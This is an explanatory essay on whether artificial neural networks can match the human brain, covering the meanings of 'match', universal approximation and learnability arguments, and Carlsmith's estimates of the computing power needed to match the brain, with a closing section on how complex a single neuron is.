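# Can neural networks match the human brain, and what do maps of brain regions say about when AGI will arrive?

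## What does it mean for a neural network to match the brain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. The idea grew out of attempts to describe nerve cells, and people have compared these programs with the brain ever since. Some people use the comparison to estimate the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. They list the regions of the brain, pair each with an AI system that does a similar job, and count the regions left without a pair. How useful this count is depends a good deal on what "match" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

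### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. It receives input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends output down a single long fibre called the axon. Inputs raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels along the axon. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so stronger input generally produces more spikes per second, not bigger ones.

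Neurons connect at synapses, which are usually tiny gaps. An arriving spike releases chemicals into the gap that make the receiving cell more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning seems to consist of changes in these strengths.

The usual estimates for the human brain are 86 billion neurons with about 7,000 synapses each, or some 600 trillion synapses in all. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* repeats these figures. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the studies behind the neuron count and argues that they support only a range, from 61 to 99 billion. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, that range puts the total between roughly 430 and 690 trillion synapses.

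The artificial unit descends from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. Modern units use graded numbers instead. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, which represents a synapse's strength, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule is to output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

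For example, a unit might have inputs of 1.0 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.6, and a bias of 0.1. The sum is (1.0 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.6) + 0.1 = 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.6. The negative weight acts like an inhibitory synapse. If the second input rises to 2.0, the sum falls to −0.3, so the unit outputs zero.

Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are right. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, described the networks in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) as "pretend neurons with pretend connections between them". The basic problem, he said, was to decide whether each connection should get stronger or weaker. If the unit above should have produced 1.0, its squared error is (0.6 − 1.0)² = 0.16, and the slope of that error with respect to each weight, found with calculus, shows which way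 to move the weight. A step of a tenth of the slope changes the weights to 0.88 and −0.56 and the bias to 0.18, which raises the output to 0.78. Real networks arrange their units in layers, each feeding the next, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight in every layer. Training repeats the step over many examples.

Artificial neural networks resemble biological ones only loosely, and each kind has features the other lacks. Real neurons fire spikes in continuous time. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that artificial networks on digital computers can use a far richer range of mathematical operations than biological ones can, and that they run in discrete ticks, which an operator can slow down or pause.

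### The main divisions of the brain

At the coarsest useful scale, anatomists distinguish these parts:

- The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet, a few millimetres thick. Each half has four lobes: occipital (vision), temporal (hearing, recognising objects, much of language), parietal (touch and the sense of space) and frontal (planning, movement, producing speech).
- The hippocampus, tucked inside the temporal lobe, forms new memories of events and helps with finding one's way.
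- The basal ganglia, clusters of cells beneath the cortex, help to select actions and to learn from reward.
- The cerebellum, at the back and underneath, tunes the timing and accuracy of movement and holds most of the brain's neurons.
- The thalamus, near the centre, passes signals from every sense but smell to the cortex, and carries traffic between cortical areas.
- The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and regulates breathing, heart rate and wakefulness.

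These one-line descriptions of what each brain region does are simplified for convenience. A survey of AI agents reposted by RealKM (2025), a knowledge-management site, includes a map of this kind but warns that most abilities emerge from networks spanning several regions. Memory, for instance, involves the hippocampus working with the frontal cortex and other areas. There is also no single agreed list of finer regions, because the number depends on how researchers draw the borders.

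### Four senses of "match"

In the weakest sense, a network matches the brain in capacity if some setting of its weights would make it compute the same function, giving the same output for every input. This sense ignores whether training would ever find that setting and how large the network would have to be. It still assumes that what brains do is compute, which two neuroscientists and a philosopher were still debating in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026).

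A more familiar kind of match is in performance, where the system does as well as people on some set of tasks. This can be observed from the system's outputs, and it holds only for the tasks somebody tested.

Matching the brain's activity means matching what happens between input and output. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour alone cannot show whether a network is a good model of the brain, because two systems with very different internals can produce the same outputs. In the test it proposes, researchers record several brains' responses to the same stimuli and measure how much those responses differ from one brain to another. The network passes if its internal responses differ from the brains' responses by no more than that. Requiring an exact match would be unfair, since no two people's brains match exactly.

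In the strictest sense, a system matches the brain in mechanism if it copies the brain's parts and how they work, such as spikes, synapses, and the wiring between particular cells. How much detail a copy needs is debated. The most detailed kind is whole-brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain that behaves as that brain does for the same internal reasons.

A network can match the brain in some of these senses but not others. A full copy of the brain's mechanism would presumably match its activity and performance too, but a match in activity or performance implies little about mechanism. Good performance shows that a network can do the tasks in question, but not whether its activity resembles the brain's. Feather and colleagues also note that a network might represent things much as one visual area does even though its overall behaviour is unlike a person's.

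Face recognition is a practical example. It is usually done with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) traces this design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the layered organisation of visual cortex, so convolutional networks are reasonable candidates for resembling the brain.

Measured by performance, neural networks do well at face recognition. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) used an international proficiency test for forensic specialists, with twenty hard pairs of photographs, thirteen showing the same person and seven showing two different people. The score was the chance of rating a same-person pair above a different-person pair, so guessing earns 50%. Ten face-recognition networks averaged 87.6%. Trained forensic examiners averaged 91.0%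 and "super-recognisers", people with a rare natural gift for faces, averaged 88.0%. The differences among these expert groups were not statistically significant. Novices averaged 76.2%.

Although people and networks scored equally, they judged the faces differently. When a pair showed two different people, the networks tended to rate the faces as more alike if humans found them less alike (average rank correlation of −0.19). On those same pairs, the ratings of super-recognisers and examiners correlated positively with each other (0.37). Seven pairs are too few to measure the size of the disagreement precisely, but the result is evidence against the idea that equal accuracy implies a shared method.

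Ratings are still outputs, so comparing activity requires looking inside the network and the brain. In *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), Guo, Ma and colleagues showed people in a brain scanner 707 four-second video clips of unfamiliar faces and ran the same clips through networks trained to identify faces. For each pair of clips, they calculated how much the two responses differed in the network and in each patch of cortex, then compared the resulting tables. The final layers, which training optimises for telling individuals apart, correlated much more weakly with brain activity than slightly earlier layers did, and even the earlier layers' correlations were low. Noisy scans can't fully explain this, because different people's responses agreed well in the face areas towards the back of the brain. The networks identify faces about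 as well as people do, but they apparently process them differently from the brain at the stage where identification happens.

Other results show a closer match between networks and people. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on faces develop many classic peculiarities of human face perception without being trained to show them. Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, found that people and one face-trained network relied on similar information, mostly the coarse pattern of light and dark, to judge whether a face was male or female. So how well network activity matches brain activity varies with the task and the layer. None of these networks matches the brain's mechanism, since none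 is a copy of the tissue that recognises faces.

### What counts as AGI

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" referred to the brain. In 1997, Mark Gubrud wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do work that would otherwise require human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes him but leaves the comparison with the brain out of its own test. It lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and social cognition, and asks what a system can accomplish, not how. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the same emphasis in earlier Google DeepMind work. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* finds no consensus among experts and still lists analogies to the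 human brain as one family of definitions, but most current quantitative proposals measure performance.

They require different levels of performance. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and weights ten cognitive components equally. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, as summarised by *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), places "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks and "Expert" at the 90th. A forecast of when AI will meet one of these standards therefore doesn't apply to the others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that performance on a set of tasks shows only as much generality as the set covers, and that the party claiming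 success usually chose the tasks.

### The argument from regions

In November 2023 an interviewer put a version of the argument to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI. The brain has fairly specialised systems for vision, higher thought, empathy and so on, the interviewer observed, so would the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, be enough for AGI, or would other designs have to join it? The transcript sits on the same web page as a chart by Thompson (2021), in *AI + the human brain*, which pairs the lobes, cerebellum and brainstem with AI products and rates progress on each. Thompson labelled the chart a simplified view, for interest only, and has since archived it as out of date. Neither he nor the interviewer set out the full chain of reasoning. Written out, with the sense of "match" at work in each step, it goes like this:

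1. *The brain divides into regions with distinct functions.* This is a claim about brains alone, so no sense of "match" enters yet. It supplies the list of things to be matched.
2. *Each function needs its own network.* The sense here is mechanism, at a coarse scale. Nobody is asking for spikes or synapses, but the machine has to copy the brain's division of labour. A stronger reading would be about capacity: that no single network could compute several of these functions.
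3. *AGI needs all of the functions, joined together.* "All of the functions" is about performance. Burnell and colleagues hold something close to it, without any reference to regions: they expect a system with a serious weakness in one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. "Joined together" brings mechanism back in, if the brain is the model for the joining. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that developers are adding modular parts in the hope of smarter systems, and that no one is sure how brain regions work together to create a coherent self.
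4. *Engineers have built some of these networks and not others.* The test is nearly always performance: a region counts as done when some product does a job like the region's. Activity sometimes enters as support, as when Thompson's page quotes research in which language models predict recordings from the brain's language areas.
5. *So the number still missing tells us how far off AGI is.* The conclusion counts matches in performance and reads the total as progress towards a machine whose layout steps 2 and 3 took from the brain. To get from a number of gaps to a number of years, it also needs some assumption about how quickly the gaps close.

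## Can a neural network, in principle, compute whatever the brain computes?

If some region of the brain computed something that no neural network could, that gap on the list would never close, and counting the others would be pointless. The first question is therefore capacity, or whether any setting of a network's weights could compute what the brain does. In 1989, mathematicians showed that suitable weights exist for a large class of functions.

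### The universal approximation theorem

George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published proofs that year for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. Landgrebe and Smith give a more general version in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They accept the theorem, although they think AGI is impossible.

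In the universal approximation theorem, f is any continuous function (roughly, one without sudden jumps) that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers, K is any closed and bounded set of inputs, such as all lists of n numbers from 0 to 1, and ε is any error greater than zero. If the rule that each hidden unit applies to its sum is continuous and is not a polynomial, then there is a network g with one finite hidden layer for which |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every x in K. Polynomials fail because a sum of cubics, for example, is never more complicated than a cubic, however many units the network has.

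A case with one input shows why this works. Write r(z) for the common rule described earlier (z if positive, otherwise zero), and combine three hidden units like this:

10·r(x − 0.4) − 20·r(x − 0.5) + 10·r(x − 0.6)

Below x = 0.4, all three units output zero. From 0.4, the first unit raises the total until it reaches 1 at x = 0.5. The second unit then switches on and brings the total back down to zero at 0.6, where the third unit cancels the downward slope so that the total stays at zero. The result is a triangular bump between 0.4 and 0.6.

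Eleven such bumps can approximate x² between 0 and 1. They are centred at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each is scaled to the height of x² at its centre. Between two neighbouring centres, the overlapping bumps add up to a straight line that joins the correct values at those centres. The network's output is therefore ten straight segments, which differ from x² by at most 0.0025. The network needs only 13 hidden units because neighbouring bumps share corners. Halving the spacing between bumps cuts the largest error to a quarter.

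The theorem guarantees a close approximation only on the chosen set K. In the same example, every bump has returned to zero at x = 2, which is outside K, so the network outputs 0 when the right answer is 4.

Size is another problem. With 100 inputs, enough for a grey image of ten by ten pixels, a grid of bumps at the same spacing would need 11^100 bumps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Functions with more structure can require far fewer hidden units. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that for one class of smooth functions, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of hidden units, whatever the number of inputs. Whether the functions that brains compute also need relatively few units is an empirical question.

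The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the weights, because the proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, as Landgrebe and Smith point out. In the example, a person chose the weights knowing the curve in advance, but training has only a finite set of examples.

Even so, the theorem refutes the stronger version of the argument from brain regions, that no single network could compute several functions. A network's output can be a list of any length, so one network can approximate a vision function and a movement function side by side. There may still be good engineering reasons to separate them.

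### Adding memory

A brain's response depends on earlier events as well as the current input. A recurrent network's response can too, because the network feeds some of its units' outputs back in as inputs at the next step. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1992 that such networks can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any algorithm.

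Their construction stores the tape as two stacks of ones and zeros, one for each side of the reading position. Each stack is encoded as a single number, which is the output of one unit. To add a symbol to the top of a stack, the network divides the number by 4, then adds 3/4 for a 1 or 1/4 for a 0. Starting from an empty stack, adding 1, 0 and 1 gives 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375. The network reads the top symbol by checking whether the number is above or below one half, and can remove it by subtracting the 3/4 or 1/4 and multiplying by 4.

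Each new symbol takes two more binary digits, so storing an endless tape requires a number with unlimited precision. A standard 32-bit number on a computer has 24 significant binary digits, enough for 12 symbols. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) therefore describe these networks as "highly idealised" in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*.

The idealisation matters less than it may seem when comparing networks with brains, because human memory is also finite. People could in principle follow any algorithm, but only with an unlimited supply of paper. A large enough recurrent network with finite precision can carry out any procedure that needs a limited amount of memory.

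### The argument from physics

These theorems apply to the brain only if a computation can reproduce its behaviour. The usual argument that one can is based on physics. The brain has a finite number of parts, which obey physical laws, and a computer with enough time and memory can calculate what those laws predict to any desired precision. So some program, and therefore some network, would behave as the brain does.

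In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stricter principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind. The argument about brains doesn't need perfection, because brains are noisy. The channels that let charge into a neuron open and close partly at random, and synapses often fail to release anything when a spike arrives, so the same brain put twice in the same situation would not do exactly the same thing. A simulation only needs to be accurate to within that variation, and it can drift from the original over time, just as a second run of the original would.

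Landgrebe and Smith make three objections. They say that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that physics has good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised settings. Both points are fair, but the argument requires only that the physics of warm tissue be computable, and no known law at that scale is uncomputable.

Next, they argue that a simulation needs a full description of the brain's forces and its starting state. For a brain, that means roughly 10^26 interacting particles and an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Nobody has such a description or could measure one. But they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, so they and the physicalists largely agree on the question of principle. Their objection is to obtaining the model, and it applies most strongly to copying one particular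 brain particle by particle, which AGI doesn't require and even brain-emulation projects don't attempt.

Finally, they say that an exact copy of a brain still couldn't forecast an open environment. That's true, but the original brain can't either, and people manage without that ability.

### Gödel's theorem and non-computable brains

The argument from physics fails if the brain uses some process that no computer can calculate. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that human mathematical insight must involve such a process, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the case in books published in 1989 and 1994. Their argument still has defenders; *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) lists it among the challenges to the computational theory of mind.

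The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system F that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. Gödel showed how to build a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove G, so G is true. If a mathematician's reasoning were equivalent to some program, it would be equivalent to some such system F. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, which F cannot prove, so the mathematician's reasoning is not equivalent to F. The same reasoning applies to every other such system.

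The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. This may be reasonable when F is a short list of axioms, but it's hard to see how they could know it when F is a complete description of their own reasoning, presumably millions of pages long. So people might be machines even if they can't tell which F describes them.

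People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, since an inconsistent one can prove anything, and it doesn't prevent a fallible program from guessing, as people do, that a system is consistent. The theorem limits what a machine can prove without ever being wrong, and mathematicians don't meet that standard.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows human thought to be computational in some sense, but not one equivalent to a Turing machine. Penrose accepts that his conclusion requires new physics, which he looks for in an unfinished theory of quantum gravity that would act in protein tubes inside neurons. There is little evidence that the brain uses any such effect, and most neuroscientists explain neurons without it.

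The brain is analogue, in that the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies smoothly, while a digital computer works in steps. Noise limits how much this difference can matter. If a voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and fluctuates randomly by 0.1 millivolts, it has about a thousand distinguishable levels, and ten binary digits can record which one it is at.

In theory, a perfectly noiseless analogue system could do more than any Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag showed this for networks whose weights are arbitrary real numbers, since the endless digits of one weight can hold a table of answers that no program could compute. The extra power depends entirely on this infinite precision. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, under fairly mild conditions, noise in the units reduces such networks to machines with a fixed amount of memory.

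The dispute over whether brains literally compute doesn't matter much here. *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley*, part of a Brains Blog debate, expresses doubt that any general theory of computation will apply to the brain, but accepts that computer models can calculate the mathematical filters neuroscientists use to describe early vision. Simulating a calculation produces its actual answer, even though simulating a storm produces no rain, and tests for AGI mostly assess answers.

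### Can training find the right network?

Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, sorted arguments for scepticism about language models by the kind of limit they rely on. Some rely on human-level language being uncomputable, and others on the models lacking the capacity for it. Some models do have capacity limits. For example, a model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words cannot add integers of arbitrary length. But he found that a surprisingly large share of the arguments are about learnability, i.e. whether a network could learn the right function from a feasible amount of data.

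Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is of this kind. They hold that human behaviour is non-ergodic, which means that averages over one long history can differ from averages over many histories. Their example, borrowed from economics, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. If human life is like this, they argue, a network's training data never come from the same distribution as the situations it will meet later, so low error in training doesn't guarantee low error in those situations. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible, and people also have to learn from a past that differs from the future.

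Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computation and that a suitable program exists, but they argue that no feasible procedure can find it by learning from data.

The claim belongs to complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n. When n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30. Some problems, such as large sudoku puzzles (Quanta Magazine, 2023), have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and P is the class of those that are also easy to solve. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

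In the formal problem, AI-by-Learning, a fictional engineer called Dr. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation, coded as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. She must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds to new situations in human-like ways. The required accuracy is very low. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like in a given situation, random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and her program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. She doesn't even have to find such a program every time she tries. Her data are free of error, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

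The proof links her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, run it several times and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so the fast method can't exist.

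Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and call current systems "decoys". They extend the argument to building a mind in pieces. If engineers could feasibly model each capacity separately and join the models, they could feasibly model the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. If this argument is right, matching the brain region by region would also fail.

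But Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof seems to use D in two senses. D is a distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program could generate, and the learning method has to work on all of them. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on Hirahara's labelled strings. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn all such distributions, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

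He supports this by applying the proof to other tasks. Every step still holds if human behaviour is replaced with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, so the proof would also rule out learning to classify those photographs. But a convolutional network learned to classify ImageNet well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

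The theorem's low bar makes it sound strong, but also makes it awkward to apply to people. Writing is human behaviour, and language models predict the next word of human text far better than chance after a few months of training. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that the likeness disappears in complex situations and under rigorous tests. That may be true, but only the tests could show it, because the theorem contains no information about human behaviour in particular.

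The obvious way to repair the proof is to show that human behaviour contains problems as hard as Hirahara's. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People have little working memory, so they do long calculations on paper, and if the data include the written steps, the rule gets much easier to learn. They also mostly follow algorithms that somebody has already written down, perhaps as computer code in the training data.

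A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some kinds of solution over others. No method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but convolutional networks suit photographs because photographs have structure. According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij, learning human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but every working learning method makes such assumptions.

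None of this proves that training *can* find a human-like program, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original proof.

In his other 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so anyone who thinks that no physical process can feasibly do this has to believe either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. I think this argument is weaker than his first reply, because evolution did not work by imitating records of human behaviour, and it had billions of years. But it does count against the broader claim that creating a human-level mind by any means is intractable.

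Results of this type can also tell us only so much about any particular machine. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues that complexity theory mostly describes how fully general solutions behave as problems grow without bound. A human brain has a fixed size, and for a fixed size a computation takes some number of steps, which may or may not be practical to run.

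## How much computing power would it take, and did forecasts built on that figure hold up?

Estimates of how many steps the brain's computation takes differ by a factor of at least ten thousand. People have been making them since the 1980s, mostly to predict when AGI will arrive. They usually measure the computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. The artificial unit in the earlier example needs four FLOPs (two multiplications and two additions) before it applies its rule. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second.

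*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most detailed estimate. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

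Both figures estimate how much computing power should be enough, rather than the minimum needed. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

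### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the signals that brain cells send to one another. On this view, a model can leave out or summarise anything else a cell does unless it changes those signals.

He starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, a range that includes the 600 trillion given earlier. He assumes that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second:

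10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13, and 10^15 × 1 = 10^15

In a simple model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes about one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real effect is more complicated. Combined with his low and high estimates of how many spikes arrive per second, this gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His best guess, 10^15, is the midpoint in powers of ten.

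A simulation must also compute whether each neuron fires. Divided among 10^11 neurons, the same range allows each one between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for this. The top figure is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of charge through the cell's membrane, and Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. Learning is a bigger source of uncertainty, but he argues that it probably fits in the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slower than spikes.

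The estimate depends heavily on the firing rate, and Carlsmith uses a lower rate than many earlier writers assumed. It also depends heavily on counting only arriving spikes. A model that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

Other considerations suggest lower numbers. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model might not have to represent each one. The brain also evolved under tight constraints: its parts are slow and unreliable, it had to fit inside a skull, and it could never be redesigned from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, though he adds that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

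### Three other methods

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing power that job requires to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and estimated that matching its detection of edges and motion takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

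Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks trained to predict the firing of its output cells need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s when scaled up to a whole retina, and the same multiplication gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because nobody has shown that those tasks require networks so large.

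He also makes an estimate from the visual cortex. A network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify an image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This assumes that the visual cortex only classifies images and does so no better than the network. Neither assumption is true, and correcting them involves guesswork. For example, if classification used a tenth of the visual cortex's capacity, and human-level classification took a hundred times more computing than the network uses, the estimate would be 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

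The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a model of the brain needs no more than one FLOP for each bit erased, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough. That assumption is the method's weak point, because a system can in principle compute without erasing anything. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling.

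Finally, the communication method compares how much information moves within brains and computers. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not vet the results. The research project AI Impacts made one such estimate, roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, by counting how often signals cross a connection.

Carlsmith acknowledges that all this settles little. His training is in philosophy, the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

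### What one chip can do

In 2020, Carlsmith used Nvidia's V100 for comparison, a chip that cost about $10,000 and reached 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's B200, now common in AI data centres, peaks at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision typical of training. So one B200 exceeds Carlsmith's best guess, about fifty would reach 10^17 FLOP/s, and roughly half a million would reach 10^21.

A computer needs memory as well as arithmetic. Storing one byte for each synapse takes between 100 and 1,000 terabytes, and a B200 has less than 0.2 terabytes of fast memory, so by this measure a brain needs at least 500 chips. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes for its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Extra arithmetic can make up for a shortage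 of memory in this way, but Carlsmith's figures assume that memory is adequate and that data always arrive on time.

### How complex is a single neuron?

The most serious challenge to the mechanistic estimate is that real neurons may do far more than add up their inputs. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron.

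The researchers used a simulated cell because nobody can yet record every input and output of a real one. The simulation modeled a pyramidal neuron, a common type with a branching tree of dendrites at each end, from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. It tracked the voltage in each small piece of the dendrites and included a dozen types of ion channel. The researchers fed it random spikes through synapses all over the dendrites, then trained networks to predict from the same input, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire.

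As a check, the researchers first tried a much simpler model neuron that only adds its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit could imitate it. Networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next all failed to imitate the detailed cell. A convolutional network succeeded, using filters that run along time instead of across an image and seven layers of 128 channels each. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, this network gave the first a higher spike probability 99% of the time. The journal version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the required depth as five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) put the size of most of these networks at about 1,000 artificial units for one biological neuron.

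Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which sit at excitatory synapses and let charge into the cell only when the arriving chemical has bound to them and the voltage nearby is already raised. The effect of one input therefore depends on nearby inputs. It also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the order of inputs matters. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, leaving faster receptors that don't depend on voltage, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well. That was still a larger network than the simplest model neuron needed, so other features of the cell contribute too.

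A network needed only four hidden units to model a single branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors. The units detected different patterns in time, and one responded most strongly to inputs that arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

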